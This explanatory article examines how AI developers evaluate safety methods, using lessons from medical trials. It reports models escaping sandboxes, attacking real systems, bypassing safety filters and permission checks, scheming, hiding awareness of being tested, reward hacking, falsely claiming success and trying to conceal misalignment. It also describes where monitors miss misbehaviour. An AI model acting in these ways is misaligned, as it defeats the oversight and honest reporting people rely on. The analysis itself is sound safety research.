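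Sherman and Strang point out that outside evaluators can have interests too. An evaluator may want the attention of debunking a popular programme, or may need more money from a government agency that wants a success. They cite a famous experiment in Kansas City, which led many people to believe that police patrols had no effect on crime. It covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to detect effects on particular crimes. A later trial with 110 crime "hot spots" found that extra patrols did reduce crime.

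It can also be hard to tell who counts as an outsider. *How evidence-based is an 'evidence-based parenting program'?*, a critical review of the parenting programme Triple P, found that people affiliated with the programme had written or influenced all but one of the papers considered. Only one paper declared a conflict of interest, although the programme's authors receive royalties. *A commentary on evidenced-based parenting programs* replied that 43% of 140 studies had no author from the University of Queensland, the developers' university. Both claims could be true, because a researcher at another university may still have ties to the programme.

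### What later comparisons found

The best evidence since Eisner's article comes from American education. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same programme, adjusting for other differences between the studies. Effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. Better programmes cannot explain the difference, because the programmes were the same. Delivery may still have differed, but Wolf and colleagues also found some evidence that developers were more likely to withhold disappointing results, which supports bias as the explanation.

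Reviews of programmes to reduce suspensions and expulsions from school are less clear. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion* found significantly smaller effects in studies by independent evaluators. It also found larger effects when nobody monitored how staff delivered the programme, which fits poorly with the fidelity explanation, since monitoring should improve delivery. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion. An Updated Systematic Review* again found the smallest effect in studies by independent evaluators, at 0.055 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero.

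Other comparisons found no clear gap. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* cites an analysis by Eisner and Humphreys in which parenting programmes had larger effects when the evaluators probably had a conflict of interest, but the difference was not significant. In 2012, criminologists examined 42 studies of police crime prevention and found that more involved evaluators did not tend to report larger effects. Those evaluators often helped plan or supervise the work, but few crime prevention programmes earn licence fees for their designers. Helping with a programme may be less of a problem than having money or a reputation at stake.

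Independent trials can also show smaller effects because the control group gets better care. In England, Michael Robling and colleagues tested the Nurse–Family Partnership with about 1,600 teenage mothers and reported in 2016 that it did not improve the main outcomes, including smoking in late pregnancy and birth weight. The control group already had free care from midwives and health visitors, which many of the American mothers in the original trials did not have, so the result doesn't show that the developers' trials were biased.

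Bias and delivery probably both contribute to the gap, but nobody has run enough studies of the kind in the middle rows of the table to say how much each contributes. The distinction is often unimportant to a school or clinic deciding whether to buy a programme, because the buyer will not get the developer's results if they depend on biased choices or on close supervision that the buyer lacks. It matters more to researchers deciding whether to improve a programme or abandon it.

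### How much does blinding help?

The Cochrane review found that manufacturers' studies were better blinded than other studies but also reported more favourable results. Blinding is meant to limit the influence of people who want a particular result, but a double-blind trial can still be biased if it uses too high a dose of the competing drug. Researchers have also found it hard to measure how much bias blinding removes.

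In 2012, Jelena Savović and colleagues combined data from 1,973 randomised trials. Trials without clear double blinding exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 13% on average. Trials that did not clearly generate a random sequence exaggerated it by 11%, and those that did not clearly hide the sequence from the people enrolling patients by 7%. The exaggeration was mainly in trials with subjective outcomes, such as pain, and there was little in trials that measured deaths, as one would expect if hope and judgement were responsible.

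MetaBLIND, a 2020 study of blinding by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues, did not confirm this. It covered 1,153 trials and distinguished between blinding patients, staff and the people who judged outcomes. The researchers calculated a ratio that would be 1 if blinded and unblinded trials found the same effect, and below 1 if unblinded trials made treatments look better. The ratio was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18) for blinding the people who judged subjective outcomes, and 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) for blinding patients who reported their own outcomes.

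The result for patients is too imprecise to rule out that unblinded trials exaggerate benefits by 39%. The result for judges makes a large average bias unlikely. But MetaBLIND compared different trials, and the unblinded ones may have differed in ways that hid a bias. Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that researchers keep using blinding and that others repeat the study.

A more direct test is to have blinded and unblinded judges assess the same patients. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, also a MetaBLIND researcher, and his colleagues found 21 trials that had done this. In their 2012 analysis, the unblinded judges exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average, though the confidence interval ran from 4% to 57%. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, for example, neurologists who knew which patients had received plasma exchange saw a benefit that blinded neurologists did not.

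Researchers probably use two sets of judges because they expect the outcome to be easy to misjudge, so 36% is likely too high for trials in general. But the figure is better evidence than MetaBLIND of how judges rate ambiguous outcomes when they know which answer would count as a success.

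## How do AI developers test their own safety methods?

The strictest test an AI developer can run on a safety method is an ablation, which compares two versions of a model that are identical except for that method. Developers publish some ablations, but many of their published results compare a new model with an older one or with nothing.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports most of its safety tests in system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. The card covers the model's dangerous abilities, its answers to harmful requests and its unprompted misbehaviour, among other things. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, and outside groups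 ran others. One outside group, METR (2026), discloses that Anthropic could review and edit its summary of the tests it ran on Mythos 5.2.

The judge in these tests may be a computer program, a person or another AI model. A program can record whether a model opened a forbidden file, and biologists can grade a laboratory plan. AI models mostly judge transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did, because there are too many for people to read. A Claude model that judges another Claude model might be lenient, as a therapist might be with her own patients. Anthropic's card includes a test for self-recognition bias, a model's tendency to judge work differently when it recognises the work as its own.

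### A score with no comparison

Some tests produce a single score. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model plans and runs a simulated covert campaign to influence public opinion. Anthropic gave this test to a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which has no safeguards, to find out what the model could do without them. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Success with simulated targets is a surrogate outcome, and nobody knows how well it predicts success with real people.

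Developers sometimes ask people to estimate the result of a comparison that was not run. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of a biology and chemistry exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 people given a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have completed it in that time without the model. Graders thought that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. These are informed guesses, but people who have just used a tool are poorly placed to judge how they would have managed without it. Having a team work on the same problem without the model would be a better test.

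Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, also complains that Anthropic does not make clear how high a score would have changed its decision. He agrees with the decision itself, that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological risk. But a developer that sets no figure beforehand can interpret almost any score as acceptable.

A single score is enough for some purposes. A company can measure how often its finished model refuses dangerous requests by counting the refusals, just as Videgård could check Janov's success rate without a control group.

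### A new model against its predecessor

The summaries of Anthropic's system cards mostly compare new models with earlier Claude models, and some of the comparisons are unflattering. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model refused malicious requests least often of the models in one set of tests. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A company that publishes such results is more open than Janov was, although it still decides which tests to run.

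The older model serves as a historical control, and a better one than medicine usually has, because the developer can rerun it on the same requests with the same judge. But the new model usually differs from the older one in much more than one safety method, so the comparison measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed.

Anthropic's tests of whether models stay inside a sandbox illustrate the problem. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, and a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox, such as a file or a password, would help the model finish.

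According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress that the task is urgent, but they never tell or permit the model to leave the sandbox. A second, secure sandbox surrounds the flawed one so that the model can't damage real systems. Anthropic ran the models without its products' usual safeguards.

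杨 also gives the share of scenarios in which each model used something from outside the sandbox without reasonable authorisation:

| Model | Unauthorised use of outside resources |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6% to 1.6% |

Luck can't explain a fall from 25.8% to 1.6% or less. If each model went through 1,700 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between 25.8% and 1.6% would be

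√(0.258 × 0.742 / 1,700 + 0.016 × 0.984 / 1,700) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points, compared with a fall of at least 24 points. Scenarios that share a sandbox design are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, but not nearly large enough to matter here.

It is much harder to say why the rate fell. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision over just the previous version, and Mythos 5 is older than that version. The newer models may have learned to respect limits, but they may also be better at finishing the task without outside help or more likely to suspect a test.

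Suppose, to simplify, that only two things changed between the old model and the new one. The developer added training on respecting limits, and the model became better at recognising tests. Two quite different explanations would produce the same published result (the figures in the middle rows are invented, and the others are approximate):

| Version of the model | Rate if the training caused the fall | Rate if recognising tests caused it |
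|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 26% | 26% |
| Training only | 2% | 25% |
| Better recognition only | 25% | 2% |
| Both changes | 1% | 1% |

The developer has measured only the top and bottom rows, which are the same under both explanations. If the training caused the fall, the model should also behave better in real use, but if better recognition caused it, the model may be almost as likely as before to leave a real sandbox. With ten changes, the developer would have measured only two of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.

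The Claude 5.5 models had rates about as low as that of Mythos 5.2, even though they include Opus 5.5, which belongs to a different line of models. The cause is therefore probably something they share with Mythos 5.2. That could still be any of several changes in how Anthropic trained its models that autumn. Anthropic's researchers have not fully worked out the reason, but they think that training examples and practice tasks that taught the models to respect boundaries may have contributed.

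How large the problem looks also depends on what Anthropic counts. Siren records whether a model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without reasonable authorisation. The fall to 1.6% or less is on the last and strictest measure. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The problem would look almost solved from the first figure alone and common from the second, but Anthropic published both figures.

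A comparison between models can also be unfair if the developer built the test around one of them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warns of this problem with scenarios its researchers found by searching for interesting failures. These scenarios often include details tailored to the models the researchers were working with, so another model may fail less often only because nobody has found the version that would make it fail.

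Regression to the mean can also make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. If a model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in each of 1,000 scenarios, researchers might keep the 100 or so in which it did. If they run the same model again on those 100, it will misbehave in only about 10. A new model that is no safer would also misbehave in about 10, and would seem to have cut misbehavior by 90%. Researchers can avoid this error by rerunning the old model on the chosen scenarios and comparing the new model with that second result.

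### Two versions of the same model

Anthropic has much better evidence about what happens when it adds safeguards around a model. It ran the same models through Siren with and without an addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The added text described the sandbox and its limits, and instructed the model to stop and report if it lacked the access it needed. Models given this text tried to reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower.

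Because only the instructions changed, Anthropic can attribute the reduction to them. The company also tested a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, and "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three safeguards, unauthorised use fell to 0% in five models and from 25.8% to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 hadn't been retrained, so the differences between it and newer models can't explain this improvement.

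If an event never occurs in 1,700 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 / 1,700, or 0.2%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it. A safeguard may work less well on scenarios it wasn't tuned on, and a developer can check this by testing it on sandboxes kept out of the tuning. Anthropic cautions that the rates in Siren are not the probabilities of misbehaviour in real use.

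Anthropic did a similar comparison for harmful requests. When it tested Mythos 5.1 on its chat website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's answers to single requests and in longer conversations. The company also gives some outside testers versions of a model with and without harmlessness training. Comparing the two can estimate the effect of that training as a whole, but not of each part.

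Developers can ablate instructions at little cost by deleting a paragraph and running the test again. Ablating a training step requires training a second version of the model without that step, which can be very expensive if the step comes early. Developers may therefore have the strongest evidence for the methods that are easiest to remove.

Researchers can also test the same model in a different situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In a follow-up, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking. This is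 evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it was sure nothing was real. It is a single case, but Anthropic published the transcript for others to examine.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the choice of comparison

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it on their own computers and remove any filter around it, and the developer can't withdraw it. Moonshot therefore tried to make the model itself less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from its training.

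Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The 90.5% is therefore K3.1 Pro's own score before the cut, and does not belong to an older model. The two comparisons give opposite impressions:

81% − 90.5% = −9.5 percentage points, against the same model before the cut

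81% − 33% = +48 percentage points, against the predecessor

Read alone, the first line suggests that Moonshot made its model safer, and the second suggests that it released a far more capable hacking tool. Both conclusions are right, because the first comparison shows whether removing the material worked and the second shows how the release changed what attackers can do with Moonshot's models.

The predecessor would be a very misleading control for the safety method. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 but received much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Kimi's announcement advertises major advances in coding, and a model that writes better programs will probably write better attacks too. If Moonshot had published only the 33% and the 81%, a reader might have thought removing cyberattack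 material made a model better at hacking.

Without the cut, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The cut reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The same change sounds more impressive as a doubling of the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The reduction may make little difference to an attacker who can try many times.

The comparison is a true ablation if Moonshot trained the two versions in the same way except for the cyberattack material. If the 90.5% came from an earlier stage of training, and Moonshot changed other things before the final version, some of the 9.5-point fall may have another cause. Chance could also explain the fall if the test had only 50 tasks, because the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. With 500 tasks it would be about 2 points, making chance an unlikely explanation.

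Maier points out that Moonshot made its announcement in a launch post instead of a technical report, and before releasing the weights, which it promised by November 4. Once the weights are out, outsiders can repeat the test on the 81% version. To check the effect of the cut, they would also need the 90.5% version, which Moonshot has an obvious reason not to publish.

### Attacking the model

In red teaming, people or AI models try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. A successful attack on the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Developers also test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Anthropic uses its own staff, outside testers and paid crowd workers for this testing. It publishes success rates for some attacks, but only the severity of the worst finding for others.

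Red teamers need no control group to show that a safeguard can fail, since one working attack is enough. They can't prove that a safeguard is secure in the same way. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, and the value of that result depends on how hard the testers tried. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, testers who make 500 independent attempts will miss the weakness about 61% of the time:

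0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

With 5,000 attempts, they would miss it less than 1% of the time. A red team that makes few attempts lacks assay sensitivity, like a drug trial too small to detect a benefit.

Testers also have to measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every request would stop every attack but be useless. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to be triggered than Opus 5's. The company accepted more wrongly blocked requests because the model had become better at cyberattacks. To find out how much protection the filters add, red teamers could run an ablation, making the same number of attempts with the filters on and off.

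### Watching the model in use

Monitoring examines what a model does once people use it for real work. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 describes automated systems that search transcripts of the model's use inside the company. They found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (individual outputs) that Anthropic monitored.

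This kind of evidence is closest to the outcome people care about because it comes from real work. But the rate includes only what the monitors detected, and there is no control group to compare it with. Even a low rate can produce many cases. At 0.01%, 100 million completions would contain 10,000 cases.

Anthropic has found that its searches can miss serious events. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests for break-ins and found three of the four described above. It found the fourth only after discovering a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

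Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but four is a small test of a detector. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the new search, so the search was more likely to find them than incidents of an unfamiliar kind. Developers can test a monitor more thoroughly by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many it catches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published with redactions, includes evaluations of the company's monitors and Claude's review of the risk assessment.

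Monitoring can also be a safety method. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. To judge how well the filter works, Anthropic needs to know how many escape attempts it misses as well as how many it stops, and it can't count the misses from the filter's alerts.

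Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Comparing real use of the two would not show the effect of those safeguards, because Anthropic vets Mythos users, who may misuse it less for that reason alone. The same selection bias arose when surgeons chose the healthier patients for shunts. An ablation avoids this bias by sending the same requests to both versions.

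Developers could add some of medicine's other safeguards with little extra work. They can hide a model's name from the judge, although the model's style may reveal it, and they can announce before a test which result will count. Running the same standard tests on every new model also makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

| Kind of test | Control group | Do the versions differ only in the safety method? | Can the judge be blind to the version? | Does it measure real use? | Is the outcome fixed in advance? |
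|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | None | No comparison | No comparison | No | Only if the developer sets a threshold first |
| New model against predecessor | Historical | No | Yes | No | Partly, if the tests are standard |
| Ablation | True control | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the developer declares it first |
| Red teaming | Usually none | Only if both versions face the same attacks | Yes, if there are two versions | Partly, since testers imitate real attackers | Rarely, since testers adapt as they go |
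| Monitoring after release | None, or earlier models | No | Yes, if there are two versions | Yes, but only what the monitors detect | Partly, for behaviour the monitors look for |

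## Which weaknesses of the case series do developers' tests share?

An AI model may behave better because it recognises a test, much as a patient may report improvement to please a therapist. This is the closest match between developers' tests and the old case series, and a control group does not always remove the problem. Developers can also mistake general progress for the effect of a safety method, misread what a model did, choose their own measures, change several things at once and stop watching too soon. They have better ways to deal with some of these problems than Janov had.

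### Models that recognise the test

The AI equivalent of demand characteristics is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran into the problem in a study with Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The researchers wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated environments, which different researchers had built by different methods so that the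 tests would not resemble the training.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This comparison is an ablation, so it is much stronger evidence than a case series. But the training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, which can by itself reduce covert actions.

The researchers could measure that effect because o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts, so they could edit the reasoning and observe what the model did next. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which o3 suspected it was being tested. When they inserted such passages, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

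Suspicion of a test therefore made o3 behave better, but the effect looks too small to explain the whole improvement. Removing it multiplied the rate of covert actions by about 1.8. If the same were true of o3 after the training, its rate without suspicion would be

0.4% × (24.2 / 13.2) ≈ 0.7%

which is still far below 13%. However, the trained model may react to suspicion more strongly than the original did, and researchers who edit a model's written reasoning can't remove a suspicion it never wrote down.

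OpenAI also measured deception in conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. The training reduced deception in these conversations by 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a reduction of about 97% in the simulated environments. The two tests count deception differently, and OpenAI does not fully understand why the results differ. Still, the smaller reduction is better evidence of what the training will do for users.

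Apollo later tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo let the model understand that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove the ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developer's intentions. When Apollo gave it no reason to do badly, the figure was 0%.

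The incentive to sandbag apparently revealed to GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. A drug trial would have a similar problem if the patients in only one group could tell which pill they were taking. But the suspicion that GPT-5.5 expressed can't account for its good result. Even if every wrong answer had come from the 48% of samples in which it expressed no suspicion, it would still have answered about 99.2% of those correctly. Suspicion that it didn't express could still have affected the result.

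That doubt is reasonable. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Researchers who relied on these disclosures would have thought awareness was falling when it was rising.

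Anthropic can partly overcome this problem by examining a model's internal activity. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases for Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, and spoken awareness in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Awareness of being tested appears to affect the newest models more. Anthropic used its internal tools to score transcripts from an automated audit, and counted those in which a model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.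 The objection is fair, because a model that suspects a test might only phrase an answer more carefully, or it might refrain from sabotage.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that tried to measure the change directly. peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this task because the added line seemed likely to be especially revealing. The result shows that Fable 5.2 can behave very differently when told that its behaviour is being measured, but not how often this happens.

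Rates of awareness are hard to compare between sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found signs of awareness in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for a version of GPT-5.4. The news site Forkast gives Apollo's later figures as 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The 22.1% and 43% figures for GPT-5.5 must come from different tests or different versions of the model. The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

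OpenAI warned that models' awareness of being tested might have distorted the results of its anti-scheming study, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness may be more common than it believes. But developers don't always agree with outsiders about how much this matters. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the test.

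OpenAI has also tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It took records of real coding work inside the company, had GPT-5.5 continue from a point partway through, and simulated the responses of outside tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to pick out the real record from each pair of real and simulated ones, the model chose correctly 52.5% of the time, close to chance, though a newer model might notice clues that it missed. OpenAI found and published a result it would not have wanted, that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than its predecessor, though nearly all the misbehaviour was of low severity.

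The evaluator METR (2026) writes in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less in tests, because the models may have learned to evade detection. METR had specific grounds for this, since OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. If a good score can increase suspicion, developers can't establish safety with better scores alone. They need other kinds of evidence, such as evidence from the model's internal activity.

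A model may have learned which behaviour earns rewards in situations that look like tests. The effect on the results would be close to that of demand characteristics, such as a patient's wish to please the therapist, though the cause may differ.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Patients often recover without treatment. The nearest equivalent for a model, which changes only when its developer changes it, is a safety score that rises from one model to the next because the newer model is more capable overall.

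In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as progress in safety. They combined each model's scores on standard capability tests into one score and checked how closely various safety scores correlated with it. Some correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others had little relation to capability, and more capable models got worse safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

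A developer can correct for this if enough earlier models have taken both tests. Suppose that among older models, every 10 extra points of capability went with 6 extra points on a truthfulness test. A new model with a new safety method is 10 points more capable and scores 8 points higher on truthfulness. The part that capability does not predict is

8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 points

The safety method can account for at most about 2 of the 8 points, and even those may have another cause. This comparison is a refined historical control, like Strayhorn's predictions for patients, and it can miss differences that the capability score doesn't measure.

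The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now long out of date, and recent results do not consistently show alignment scores rising with capability. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which fits that pattern. But Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

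OpenAI reports the share of acceptable answers to difficult requests in nine categories, such as harassment and self-harm. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the share rose in seven categories. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it rose in three and fell in six, though OpenAI says most of the falls were not statistically significant. A more capable model evidently does not always score better on this test.

Even the earlier gains are hard to interpret, because OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Rerunning the older model on those cases corrects for regression to the mean, but the cases still overrepresent that model's lasting weaknesses. Suppose two models each consistently fail on 5% of all requests, with no overlap between the two sets of failures. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%,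 although they fail equally often overall.

General training may also improve safety scores by teaching models what evaluators reward. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* notes that visible misbehaviour is declining in the leading models and asks whether they are becoming aligned or getting better at doing what they think the grader rewards. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo found that the reinforcement learning used for real products increases this reward-seeking. OpenAI's anti-scheming study had already found that ordinary capability training makes models more aware of tests. A company's safety scores could therefore rise after training unrelated to safety, even if its models became no safer.

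This parallel is looser than the one with evaluation awareness. Back pain usually eases by itself, whereas a more capable model may be safer in some respects and more dangerous in others. If a model gives fewer false answers because it knows more, and not because of a safety method, its users still benefit. The developer's mistake would be to credit a particular safety method for the improvement and then rely on it in the next model.

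### Cheating and other misread outcomes

Surgeons often mistook patients' apathy after a lobotomy for recovery. Evaluators can likewise mistake a high score for real success, though the best-documented example comes from a test of capability rather than safety. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. This length is the model's time horizon. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's successes and found that some came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only the legitimate successes.

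A similar thing happened on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. AISI built a monitor to catch cheating in its own capability tests, but warns that the monitor may miss some, so its figures for cheating are lower bounds. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems.

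Cheating on a capability test makes a model look more able, and so perhaps more dangerous, than it is. In a safety test, the same kind of error can falsely reassure. peralice first saw almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments and thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. The automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, and that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it reported.

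Apollo checked for this kind of lie by giving GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. A tester who accepted the models' own reports would have counted these false claims as successes, just as a therapist who accepts a faked primal counts it as a cure.

Errors can also make a model look worse. GPT-5.5's score for hateful content fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, and OpenAI attributed the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. The explanation is plausible, but developers are more likely to investigate a bad score than a good one. A therapist who checks only his failures for mistakes will also overestimate his success rate.

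OpenAI published an unusually informative check on one of its own judges, a monitor that rates misbehaviour by the company's coding agents from 0 to 4. People mainly review cases that it rates 3 or 4. The monitor repeatedly rated 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had rated 3, and 97.6% of its ratings were 3 or higher. OpenAI then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a type nobody had anticipated. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half a 3. Most serious misbehaviour of an unfamiliar kind would therefore not have reached the usual human review. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to catch such cases.

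Evaluators of AI models have one advantage over the lobotomy surgeons, because they usually keep a full transcript and can reread it when they doubt a result. The transcript helps only if someone checks it, and METR's first estimate would have stood if nobody had.

### Who chooses the measure and who judges the answers

Psychotherapy researchers tend to find that the therapy they favour works best, and their choice of which outcome to measure can contribute to this. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) name conflicts of interest as a key problem when AI companies assess their own models. They distinguish developing a test from running it, and suggest that governments, their contractors or grant-funded outsiders could develop some of the tests instead.

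Even a developer that reports honestly has a lot of freedom in choosing which results to publish, as the GPT-5.5 card shows. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per response. OpenAI published both figures, but a company that wanted to impress readers could have published only the 23%.

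OpenAI also changed how it scores HealthBench, its test of health advice. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something the graders want, so OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, which reduces its score to

64.2 − 2.99 × (4,222 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 50.9

| Model | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
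|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

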